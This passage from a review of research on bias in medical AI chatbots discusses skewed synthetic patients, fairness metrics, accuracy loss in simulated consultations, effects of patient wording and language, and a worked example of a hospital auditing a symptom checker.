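| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
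| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 16 for DeepSeek-R1. For sex, the figures were 10 and 12. GPT-4 had been off by that much in 12 conditions each for race and sex, and it had overrepresented Black patients by a median of 15 points. All three models overrepresented Black patients in cases of sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure. The newer models were therefore no better, although Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts.

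A model could produce numbers like these even if its statistics were correct. If 55% of people with a disease are men, a model that always describes the most typical patient will write about a man every time and be off by 45 percentage points. Docking and colleagues consider this a possible explanation. In 20 samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found remarks that a disease was more prevalent in some group, but no rates.

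Giving models the real distribution may not help much. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to follow it, but all five deviated significantly from it for all ten diseases tested. The software requested one patient at a time, so a model had no record of the patients it had already described.

Xing and Gouliev also had the models rank possible diagnoses for ten real emergency cases, changing only the patient's race. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences, although both had invented unrepresentative patients. Ten cases are too few to rule out an effect on diagnosis, but the result is a reason not to infer one from the invented patients. Skewed cases can still do harm in other ways. For example, a medical student who learns about sarcoidosis only from Black patients may be slower to recognise it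 in anyone else.

### Telling a true base rate from an exaggerated one

A base rate is how common a condition is in a group before anyone considers a particular patient's symptoms. The invented cases show what share of patients with a disease are Black, but a doctor needs to know how likely a Black patient is to have it. If *s* is the Black share of patients and *b* the Black share of the population, then

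relative risk = (*s* ÷ *b*) ÷ [(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *b*)].

About 13% of Americans are Black. If 40% of Americans with a disease are Black, a Black American is 4.5 times as likely as others to have it. If a model behaved as if the share were 60%, it would correctly treat Black people as being at higher risk, but it would put their risk at 10 times that of others, more than double the true ratio.

A model can also misapply an accurate base rate. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots, including this year's versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The models chose the child from a low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of them usually chose Black and Hispanic children over White ones. American statistics show higher rates in these groups, but the prompt stated that all other conditions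 were equal. If diet, sleep and neighbourhood explain the gap between Black and White children, two children who match on all of these should have the same risk.

Base rates also vary by place. Western models tended to rate the rural child as being at higher risk, while Chinese models tended to rate the urban child higher, even though every question was in English. Either answer could be right depending on the country, which the questions did not specify.

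Strong evidence about the patient should largely override the base rate. Suppose that among people with a certain cough, 6% of one group and 2% of another have a disease, and a biopsy result then multiplies the odds of disease by 1,000. The probabilities rise to 98% and 95%, so both patients should get the same diagnosis. If a tester adds this kind of evidence to a case and the patient's group still changes the diagnosis, the model is relying on group membership far more than any base rate justifies.

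### Registering defensible differences in advance

One remedy is to write down which differences are medically justified before running the test, so that nobody can invent a justification afterwards. Bellibatlu and colleagues include a register of these differences in FairMedAgent. For each combination of patient trait and decision, it can exempt a difference in one direction only. For example, earlier follow-up and more referrals are defensible for patients with limited English, but later follow-up and fewer referrals are not. The register allows no exemption for insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency, or for stigmatising language about anyone.

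The one-way rule is sensible because exempting differences in both directions would excuse the disparities the test looks for. But the rule doesn't limit the size of a difference, so a model could refer every patient with limited English to a specialist, whatever the complaint, and stay within it. The register also leaves out age, because doctors both under-triage older patients and overtreat some who are dying. Leaving it out avoids excusing either harm, but a correct adjustment for age can then count against a model.

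The exemptions are also too general for many cases. Sex should affect the advice for abdominal pain but not for a broken wrist, so a register would have to set exemptions case by case. The developers wrote the current entries themselves, without formal review by clinicians. Even a review might not settle the entries, since the physicians in Google's study agreed only modestly on when two patients should get different answers.

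### Counting flips within an acceptable range

For many cases, more than one decision is reasonable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians set a range of acceptable actions for each case, and that testers count a flip only when both decisions fall inside it:

within-range flip rate = flips with both decisions acceptable ÷ cases with both decisions acceptable.

This separates sensitivity to identity from medical error, but it discards the worst outcomes. Suppose urgency levels 2 and 3 are both acceptable in 100 emergencies. In 80 of them, the model gives both the man and the woman an acceptable level, but in 8 of those 80 one gets level 2 and the other level 3, so the within-range flip rate is 10%. In the other 20, the man gets level 3 and the woman gets level 4, which is dangerous, but the rate leaves these cases out. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely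 on other measures to find such cases.

A developer could also game the measure. A model that gave everyone the same urgency level would get a perfect score of zero, and one that moved borderline patients out of the range would remove them from the calculation. FairMedAgent therefore requires a minimum level of medical skill, some variety in the model's decisions and enough borderline cases.

The measure still has two problems. The ranges come from published guidelines, so if the guidelines undertreat everybody, the measure won't detect undertreatment by a model that follows them. The clinicians who set a range are also not supposed to know the patient's identity, so the man and woman with identical creatinine levels would share a range even though they need different ones. Nobody has yet used the measure on a model. By September 2026, a single geriatrician had reviewed four draft ranges,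 two of them outside her specialty.

### Rewarding models that recognise differences

A third remedy is to score models on whether they recognize when a difference between groups matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 of them counted any difference in how groups were treated as a fault. They built eight new benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question asks which item a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law generally protects the hijab.

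The benchmarks have two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first kind of question that the model gets right. *Contextual awareness* checks that it does not simply see differences everywhere:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was justified).

Suppose a medical version had 100 cases in which sex should change the advice and 100 in which it should not. A model that correctly changes its advice in 60 of the first group and needlessly changes it in 40 of the second scores 0.6 on both measures. A model that always ignores sex scores zero on difference awareness, although it would get a perfect score on an invariance test.

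Of the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness, and sometimes led it to replace a correct answer with a false claim that two groups were the same. Adding such an instruction to a hospital chatbot could therefore worsen its advice for patients whose sex or age matters.

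Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models often recognise the differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether the situation called for different treatment before answering. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons with other prompting methods. But correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer, so the two steps are less closely connected than the method's design implies.

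Neither study covers medicine, and Wang, Phan and colleagues list medical reasons for different treatment among the topics they left out. The two scores would transfer easily to medicine, because they require only cases where patients should be treated differently, cases where they should not, and agreement on which cases belong in each group. That agreement would be easy to reach for creatinine but much harder for social circumstances.

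### Should homelessness change the advice?

Researchers penalise models both for responding to a patient's social circumstances and for ignoring them. Omar and colleagues' audit counted a higher rate of mental health referrals for unhoused patients as bias. In WHBench, a women's health benchmark, models lose marks if they fail to consider poverty or lack of insurance.

The best reason to change the advice is that patients cannot benefit from a plan they cannot follow. Suppose two people have the same spreading skin infection of the leg, but one of them sleeps outdoors. The usual advice is to take antibiotics, rest with the leg raised and return if the redness spreads. The person sleeping outdoors may have nowhere to lie down, no safe place for the tablets and nobody to notice if they become confused. Admitting that person to hospital may be reasonable even if the other can be treated at home.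 Homelessness also raises the risk of some illnesses, such as tuberculosis and hypothermia, so ignoring it could delay a diagnosis.

The best argument against treating patients differently because of a label such as "unhoused" is that the label gives little information and invites a great deal of prejudice. It doesn't indicate whether someone sleeps in a doorway or on a friend's sofa. It may instead bring to mind addiction and mental illness, and a doctor influenced by that stereotype may send a patient with chest pain to a psychiatrist instead of a cardiologist. Almost any disparity can also be mistaken for sensitivity to circumstances. For example, a model that offers poorer patients fewer scans might seem to be sparing them the cost.

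The first argument is stronger when deciding how to deliver care, and the second when deciding whether a patient deserves pain relief or urgent attention. FairMedAgent's rule on insurance makes a similar distinction. This distinction is imperfect because homelessness can also affect the diagnosis, but an adjustment should at least have a specific reason, such as exposure to cold.

A tester can check whether that reason applies by stating the same practical facts in every version of a case. Both patients with the leg infection might have nowhere to rest and nobody to watch over them, one because he is homeless and the other because he is travelling alone and his hotel has closed. A model that offers both men a hospital bed is responding to their circumstances, but if it adds a psychiatric assessment only for the homeless man, the addition is a response to the label "homeless".

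## What changes when the patient is in conversation

Nearly all the tests described so far give the model a finished case, in which someone has already decided which facts matter and written them down. A patient who types a complaint into a chatbot supplies only some of those facts, and the chatbot has to ask for the rest. It can therefore harm a patient by leaving out a question, even if everything it writes is true and polite.

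*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two conversations that begin with the same sentence about a three-week headache. The patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if it is treated late. In the first conversation, the model asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and changes in vision, and reaches the right diagnosis. In the second, it asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. A written case that mentioned the tender scalp would have hidden this failure, because the model would not have needed to ask about it.

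### What a conversation costs in accuracy

Most multi-turn tests use a simulated patient, a language model that plays a patient from a written profile. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, tested 11 models this way. Each model asked questions for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 then made every diagnosis, so any difference in accuracy came from the questioning. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases when it saw only the opening complaint, and in 85.2% when it saw the full profile. With the best questioner, GPT-4o, it was right in 69.2%. The questions therefore recovered

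(69.2 − 40.4) ÷ (85.2 − 40.4) = 64%

of the accuracy that the full profile would have added. The weakest questioner, a small medical model called HuatuoGPT-o1, recovered only 13%.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl et al., 2026) had each model question a simulated patient and make the diagnosis. The study turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records, and 15 models diagnosed each case from the record and again from a conversation of up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in conversation. Kimi K2.5, the most accurate model in conversation, dropped from 72% to 42%, and GPT-4o from 67% to 32%. Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 hard cases and averaged 48%, compared with 27% for five models. Those five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

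*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) found that the accuracy of six older models differed by at most 6 points between written cases and ordinary conversations. Its simulated patient opened with a detailed account, including medical history and test findings, whereas the patient in MedRoundsQA revealed facts mainly in answer to questions. Models therefore seem to lose little accuracy from taking turns, but a lot from having to ask for the facts.

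A model can also fail when it has the facts it needs. Mohamed and colleagues labelled 943 failed consultations and found that in 40% of them, the model hedged or gave general advice about further tests, even when it had enough evidence to commit to a diagnosis. In 30%, it had never asked a decisive question.

### The patient's opening words

*AskDoc* (Gupta, 2025) studied posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. At least 90% of the people gave their age and gender, but 80% did not give their race. A chatbot that receives such a message usually isn't told the patient's race, but it can react to the patient's spelling, vocabulary and level of detail, all of which can differ between groups. For example, very short, uninformative prompts led to less valid answers in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025).

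In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed features of patients' messages that should not affect the advice. They used 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, all chosen so that gender was medically irrelevant. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model answered each message three times. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. A separate experiment used about 1,300 exam cases to test diagnosis in conversation.

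The first two columns of numbers below give percentage points above the variation between reruns of the original message. The last column gives the drop in diagnostic accuracy, also in percentage points.

| Change to the text | Advice on managing at home changed | Care wrongly reduced to managing at home | Accuracy lost in multi-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
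| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 | Not tested |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.9 | Not tested |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | 8.0 |

The average excess of 7.3 points in the first column means that the new wording typically moved the chance of home-care advice by about 27 percentage points in one direction or the other. This follows from the flip-rate equation, in which the excess over the instability floor equals the squared change in probability, averaged over cases. The square root of 0.073 is 0.27. The calculation assumes that replies to the altered messages were as stable as replies to the originals. If the altered messages made the models less consistent, the true shift was smaller.

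Some changes to the messages affected women more. With extra spaces inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. The researchers also removed every sign of gender and had each model guess the writer's gender. Similar gaps appeared between the messages attributed to women and those attributed to men. But the two groups of messages described different complaints, so the models may have been reacting partly to the illness.

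In tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points in multi-turn conversation and 7.5 points with an ordinary written case, so their figures do not support their claim that conversation amplifies these problems. The losses were also nearly the same for every change, from swapping gender to adding capitals. Something common to all the altered texts, such as how the researchers processed them, may therefore have caused part of the loss.

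Patients also describe illness differently from textbooks. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, one that focused on money and work, and one that focused on family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the second and 53.1% in the third.

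In one case, the clinical version notes that a patient with dementia has "no hallucinations", while in the family voice he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version, but with the family voice, eight of 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. They apparently treated the mention of spirits as a symptom, although the patient denied seeing any.

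The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra details. Neither difference explained the gap, which was about the same for shorter and longer retellings. In 84 cases, a software error left the whole original text at the end of the story about money, and the models still lost 6.8 points. But the researchers generated the clinical voice with a lower randomness setting than the other two, so they do not attribute the whole gap to style.

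Like the chatbot that under-triaged patients who felt "heavy and worn out", these models could be less accurate for one group even if no message stated the patient's group. If 20% of group A and 50% of group B told their story in a voice that lowers accuracy by 9.6 points, group B's average accuracy would be 0.3 × 9.6 = 2.9 points lower than group A's. The real gap depends on how people in each group write, which this experiment did not measure. None of the three voices is a dialect, but Singh and colleagues cite separate evidence that dialect alone elicits covert prejudice from general-purpose models.

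Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having a model rewrite the story as a clinical case and answer from that version halved the gap and raised accuracy on stories told in the patients' voices by 3.9 points. But the model sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting, which would be dangerous if a doctor mistook them for the patient's own account.

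### What earlier notes add

A hospital chatbot may read a patient's records before the conversation starts, so a doctor's choice of words can also affect the advice. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put stigmatising language into notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, but kept the vital signs and test results the same. Some phrases cast doubt on the patient, such as "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10, in place of the neutral "still has 10/10 pain". Others blamed or belittled the patient.

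Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose one of four treatment plans for each patient. The least responsive plan scored 0 points, the two in the middle scored 50 each, and the most comprehensive scored 100. Stigmatising notes generally led to less intensive care. A single stigmatising sentence shifted decisions, and more sentences shifted them further. Phrases that expressed doubt had the largest effect on treatment. The effect was greatest for fibromyalgia, possibly because no blood test or scan can confirm the patient's account.

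The researchers also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and, for three of the conditions, races. These changes had far smaller effects than the stigmatising language. A test that changed only the patient's identity would have made the models look nearly fair. But if doctors at a hospital wrote more suspiciously about one group, the same models would give that group less care.

The study probably overstates the effect of tone alone, because some of its paired phrases also differ in factual content. In one neutral note the patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, and in the stigmatising version he "frequently" overuses it. The scoring also counts more care as better. For knee pain, a model gets full marks only if it orders an MRI and refers the patient to a surgeon.

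Extra reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model rewrite the notes in neutral language worked less well, although rewriting had helped in the study by Singh and colleagues. Leaving out a patient's remarks about money, as in that study, is easier than neutralising a note about "poor effort" in a movement test. For the note, the model has to recognise that the phrase is the doctor's judgement and that pain may have limited the movement.

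### Which questions the model asks

In a conversation, the patient's way of speaking also influences what the model asks next. In a study by Mohamed and colleagues, simulated patients presented the same facts with different levels of education, fluency in English, emotional tones and occupations. Diagnostic accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower for the least educated patients than for the most educated. Accuracy was also lower when patients spoke broken English or talked like manual workers. Emotional tone had only modest effects, which varied between models.

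One of their cases, a patient with heart failure, shows how this can happen. In the highly educated version, the patient mentions rapid weight gain and swelling. The model then asks whether he gets breathless lying down, which points to the right diagnosis. In the less educated version, he talks about eating too much salt, and the model settles on a vague stomach complaint. Both versions of the patient have the same symptoms and would have answered the breathlessness question the same way.

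Scoring the questions for relevance would not reveal this problem. For each of the 15 models, 90% to 99% of the questions were relevant, but they obtained only 10% to 37% of the facts in the patient's record. Obtaining more facts did not guarantee a better diagnosis either. Kimi K2.5 obtained 14% of the facts and was the most accurate model in conversation, while HuatuoGPT obtained 37% and was less accurate. Diagnosis depends most on whether the model asks the few questions that separate one illness from another.

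### What the patient discloses

A patient may answer a good question vaguely or incompletely. Gong and colleagues measured the effect by making their simulated patients more realistic one step at a time. With a cooperative patient, GPT-4o-mini obtained 51% of the relevant facts and diagnosed 57.6% of cases correctly. Limiting the patient to three facts per answer reduced the share of facts obtained to 44% but barely changed accuracy. When the patient also used vague, everyday language, accuracy fell to 52.0%. Adding poor memory and strong emotions lowered it to 51.4%.

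Patients may also arrive with a diagnosis in mind. In a test by Zuo and colleagues, simulated patients insisted on a wrong but plausible explanation while still mentioning the facts against it. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 82% to 74%, and GPT-3.5 from 64% to 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the patient's theory, compared with the third expected by chance. ChatGPT Health failed in a similar way, giving weaker triage advice when a relative played down the symptoms.

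The researchers tried to correct this by having a reasoning model, o1-mini, make the final diagnosis from the other model's conversation. Most results improved, but accuracy with insistent patients reached only 64% to 76%. When o1-mini talked to the same kind of patient itself, it scored 85%. Much of the error therefore arose during the conversation, either because the first model asked poor questions or because its replies endorsed the patient's theory.

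These patients were an extreme case, since the researchers chose the most misleading of the wrong answers and the patients never changed their minds. The test also did not compare social groups. The failure would become a social bias if members of one group more often had to rely on diagnosing themselves, for example because they could not afford to see a doctor first.

### When the model stops asking

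Giving every patient the same number of questions can still disadvantage those who are harder to understand. Suppose each question has a 30% chance of drawing out the decisive fact from a patient who speaks precisely, and a 20% chance with one who speaks vaguely. If the model stops after six questions, its chances of having learned the fact are

1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% and 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%.

After 12 questions, the chances are 99% and 93%, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to about 6.

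Longer conversations help only if the model keeps asking useful questions. In MedRoundsQA, the models ended 45% to nearly 100% of conversations before the limit, but allowing more than 6 to 12 turns usually brought little improvement. The additional questions were mostly about topics the model had already covered. The physicians averaged about seven turns, compared with 12 for the models, and made nearly twice as many correct diagnoses. Testers should therefore check what information a model had not gathered when it ended the conversation, as well as how many turns it took.

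### The advice and its tone

Advice that is medically correct can still fail a patient who cannot understand it. The usual measure of reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

Text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word has a grade of 5.6. With 20 words and 1.7 syllables, the grade is 12.3.

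In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 explained a diagnosis to 156 invented patients. On several readability measures, the explanations averaged roughly grades 9 to 13, above the grades 6 to 8 that health authorities commonly recommend. Claude wrote at grade 6.8 for patients with no more than a high school education and at grade 12.1 for those with a medical degree. This difference is helpful, but the prompt had stated the patient's education, and a patient who does not mention it may receive text that is too hard. Reading level did not differ consistently by gender or region of origin.

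*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) found differences between patient groups in 42,000 answers from a small Llama 3 model. Advice to intersex patients had an average reading grade level of 24.6, compared with 22.7 for women and 22.5 for men. Advice to Indigenous patients was also harder to read than advice to White or Asian patients, particularly on mental health. But a grade level above 22 is implausible for ordinary medical advice. The readability formula treats a list without full stops as one long sentence, so some of the differences may come from layout.

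Tone can also vary between patients. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude rate how much each explanation shared the patient's feelings, on a scale from 1 to 3. Explanations to people with chronic heart disease scored nearly a point lower than those to people with Alzheimer's disease. Gender and region made no significant difference. But the two models' ratings agreed poorly, and only GPT-4o rated explanations to middle-aged patients as less empathetic.

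A chatbot can be sympathetic but inaccurate. In tests by Gong and colleagues, a medical model called UltraMedical had the highest empathy score, 0.88 out of 1, but its questions led to a correct diagnosis in 54% of cases. GPT-5-Chat scored 0.46 for empathy and 68% for accuracy. Patients can judge a chatbot's tone, but they are much less likely to notice that it failed to ask a question. Satisfaction ratings could therefore favour the less accurate model.

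Some rubrics now grade how a model conducts the whole conversation. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) deducts points when a model repeats a question, suggests the answer it expects or plays down the patient's concerns. A tester could compare these deductions across patient groups to see, for example, whether a chatbot plays down women's concerns more often than men's, even when its final advice is the same.

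### Languages other than English

The 2022 taxonomy lists lower performance for some languages as a separate risk. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested for this with 28,800 health questions in 15 languages and 13 models. They grouped the languages by how much training text is available, from English, Arabic and Hindi at the top to Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali at the bottom. They conclude that, overall, models do best in the group with the most training text and worst in the group with the least.

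The clearest example is honesty, which the researchers measured by telling models to decline a question if they were unsure. Every model declined least often in the languages with the least training text. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, declined 91% of the time in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but only 25% of the time in those languages. A Somali speaker would therefore be more likely than a Russian speaker to get a confident guess.

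Other results do not follow this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided gendered words in 57% of answers in the top group, 84% in the middle group and 53% in the bottom group. Grammar may explain some of the variation, because Bengali pronouns do not mark gender and many Russian ones do. A score for gender-neutral wording is therefore a poor way to compare fairness across languages.

All of these tests used single questions, so they may understate the effect of bias in a conversation. Suppose a model understands 98% of a patient's replies in one language and 93% in another. If its errors are independent, it will understand all ten replies in a consultation 82% of the time in the first language and 48% in the second. A small gap between languages on single questions can become a large one over a consultation, unless the model notices its mistakes and asks the patient to repeat something.

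### Comparing conversations that diverge

In a conversation, the two versions of the patient in a counterfactual test stay matched only until the model replies to them differently. The patients then answer different questions, so the model has different information about each. This also happens by chance when the same patient is run twice. If the two runs have a 10% chance at each turn of getting materially different questions, about 65% of pairs will have diverged after ten turns (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

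Researchers can still compare final outcomes fairly. If two sets of patients have identical medical facts and differ only in how they speak, any average difference in diagnosis across many conversations, beyond what chance would produce, must come from how they speak. This comparison cannot show which turn caused the difference. The model may have asked the wrong question, misunderstood a good answer or drawn the wrong conclusion.

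Researchers have found ways to separate these causes. Mohamed and colleagues give every version of a patient the same record, and the patient must admit uncertainty when a question goes beyond that record. Chouayfati and colleagues write the patient's sentences in advance and have another model select the one that fits each question. They also link each question to a list of symptoms and diseases, which in the headache example would show that the second model had asked only about causes of ordinary headaches. Gong and colleagues give different models the same finished conversations to test diagnosis separately from questioning.

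These controls make the results easier to interpret but the conversations less natural. A patient with a fixed set of sentences cannot misunderstand a question in a new way, become annoyed by a condescending remark or decide to stop answering. If a chatbot's manner made some patients withhold information, this kind of test would probably miss it.

### Simulated patients and real ones

A simulated patient may itself be a stereotype. When a tester tells a language model to speak like a manual worker with little education, its replies reflect what it has learned about such people. A drop in the tested model's accuracy then shows how it responds to another model's caricature, which real manual workers may not resemble.

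Mohamed and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the model that played the patient. When they tried different patient models on 100 cases, GPT-4o's accuracy as the doctor stayed within 2 points, so the choice of patient model mattered little overall. The personas may still have been unrealistic, since all the patient models could share the same stereotypes.

In the study by Singh and colleagues, three physicians rated the realism of the retellings from 1 to 5. The clinical voice averaged 4.89, the voice about money 4.64 and the voice about family 4.19, but the physicians hardly agreed with one another. The researchers therefore treat the voices as templates and do not claim that they represent real communities. Asking members of those communities would be a better check of realism. Chouayfati and colleagues instead generate their patients' sentences with a model trained on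 real users' chats with ChatGPT. This should capture how people type, but mainly people who already use chatbots.

Research with human participants suggests that simulations may understate the difficulty. Mohamed and colleagues cite a randomised study by Bean and others with 1,298 people. Models alone identified the conditions in 94.9% of medical scenarios, but people using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%. The participants were not ill themselves, but they chose their own words and had to make sense of the replies.

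Researchers have begun to study real patients too. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 of 114 patients at a primary care clinic completed a conversation with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. About 49% of the patients were White and 26% Black, and 55% reported high health literacy. Two people had to stop because their chats showed that they met the study's exclusion criteria, one for a reason related to pregnancy and the other for a reason related to mental health.

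A study this small could detect only very large gaps between groups. With 49 White and 26 Black patients and an error rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates would extend about 24 percentage points in either direction. Companies' chat logs contain far more conversations, but an auditor would still need to know which group each patient belonged to. If most users do not state their race, as on the Reddit forum, the auditor would have to ask them or infer it from their wording, and the audit is meant to measure the effects of that same wording.

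## Building an audit of a medical chatbot from the taxonomies

Suppose a hospital in an American city wants to put a symptom-checking chatbot on its website. Patients would describe their complaint in English or Spanish and answer the chatbot's questions. The chatbot would then recommend a visit to the emergency department, a same-day visit to a doctor, an appointment within a week, or care at home. It would also send a summary to the hospital's nurse line. The hospital wants to check for unfair output before launch. Its figures are hypothetical, but any such audit involves the same decisions.

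### Defining the use and the patients

The hospital first writes down what the chatbot will do and for whom. The hospital expects 40,000 conversations a year, of which about 2,000 will concern emergencies. Since 30% of callers to its nurse line speak Spanish, about 600 of those emergency conversations will probably be in Spanish.

The hospital uses these facts to choose which groups to compare. Spanish speakers come first, because there are many of them and models often do worse in languages other than English. The hospital also compares women with men, Black patients with White patients, and homeless patients with housed ones. It lists the groups it has not tested, such as Vietnamese speakers, so that nobody assumes the chatbot is safe for them.

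### Choosing the harms

The hospital then goes through the 2022 taxonomy and the 2023 survey. It removes disinformation, cyberattacks and damage to creative work, which have little to do with a symptom checker. Privacy leaks and overreliance could occur, but they would affect all groups, so the hospital leaves them to its security and patient safety staff. It combines stereotyping, derogatory language and toxicity into one harm because the same reader can look for all three.

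The hospital should remove a harm from the list only if it cannot arise in this setting. If the vendor promises that the chatbot never recommends a drug dose, the hospital should try to make it recommend one, in both languages, before removing wrong dosages from the list.

It also adds clinical harms, the most dangerous of which is under-triage. The general lists cover under-triage only as poor performance. Google's medical dimensions include failing to challenge a biased premise and omitting structural causes. A symptom checker that omits structural causes can recommend a plan that the patient cannot follow. Earlier audits suggest adding the failure to ask the decisive question and referrals to a psychiatrist without a medical reason.

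### Tying a harm to the setting with a risk card

"Lower performance for some languages" is still too vague to test. Derczynski and colleagues proposed risk cards, short documents that supplement broad taxonomies by making such harms specific. They distinguish a hazard, such as a bottle of bleach, from the harm it can cause, such as a burn. The risk is how likely and how serious that harm would be. Here the hazard is the chatbot's weak Spanish, and the harm is that a patient having a heart attack stays at home.

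A card has six parts, which the hospital might fill in like this:

| Part of the card | Hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Name and description | Under-triage in Spanish: the chatbot rates an emergency as less urgent than it is |
| Evidence or realistic scenario | A man having a heart attack describes tightness in his chest, and the chatbot takes it for indigestion |
| Place in existing taxonomies | Lower performance for some languages and groups; material harm from poor information |
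| Who could suffer which harm | Patients: death or lasting injury. Hospital: legal claims and loss of trust |
| What must happen first | The patient believes the advice, and nobody corrects it in time |
| Sample prompt and output | The man's message, and a reply that recommends an antacid |

The fifth part is especially useful because it shows where the hospital could intervene. If a bilingual nurse read every Spanish summary within ten minutes, the risk would fall even if the chatbot's Spanish did not improve.

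Derczynski and colleagues advise against naming the model that produced the sample output, because models change quickly. That makes sense for a public collection of cards, but the hospital needs to record the exact model version to repeat the test. A card also doesn't specify a measure or an acceptable result, so the hospital has to add both.

### Setting the tests and limits

To test for under-triage, the hospital takes 600 emergencies from old nurse-line records, and clinicians set the acceptable urgency levels for each. A simulated patient presents every case once in English and once in Spanish, with the Spanish wording checked by local speakers. The hospital then measures the difference between the two under-triage rates.

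The hospital sets the largest gap it will tolerate, 4 percentage points, before anyone sees a result, because it is tempting to excuse a gap afterwards. With 600 Spanish-language emergencies a year, a gap of that size could mean 24 extra patients wrongly told to wait, and the people who approve the limit should see that number. Halving the limit to 2 points would require about four times as many cases in the audit.

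A limit on the gap alone would allow a chatbot that was equally dangerous for everyone. The hospital therefore also requires an under-triage rate of no more than 10% in each language.

Suppose the chatbot under-triages 78 cases only in Spanish, 18 only in English and 24 in both. With *b* = 78, *c* = 18 and *n* = 600,

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = 10 points

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n* = 1.6 points.

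The 90% confidence interval runs from 7.4 to 12.6 points. The chatbot passes a comparison if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is undecided and the hospital needs more cases.

The hospital doesn't correct for multiple comparisons here because such corrections prevent false alarms, and its main concern is that an unfair chatbot will pass. The chatbot has to pass every comparison, so adding more doesn't make it easier for an unfair one to pass.

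### Who judges disputed answers

A model can grade thousands of replies, but people have to check the grades. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), had GPT-5 grade 11 models on 690 medical scenarios. Human reviewers checked 10% of the answers, including all the high-risk ones and a random sample of routine ones. They found cases where a model changed its recommendation based on the patient's identity, for no clinical reason, and the grader did not always flag them. The grader also scored sympathetic replies too highly when they left out a necessary safety step.

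In a similar procedure at the hospital, two people read every reply the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes, because reading only the flagged replies would not show what the grader misses. If the two readers disagree, the reply goes to an emergency physician, a bilingual triage nurse and a patient representative.

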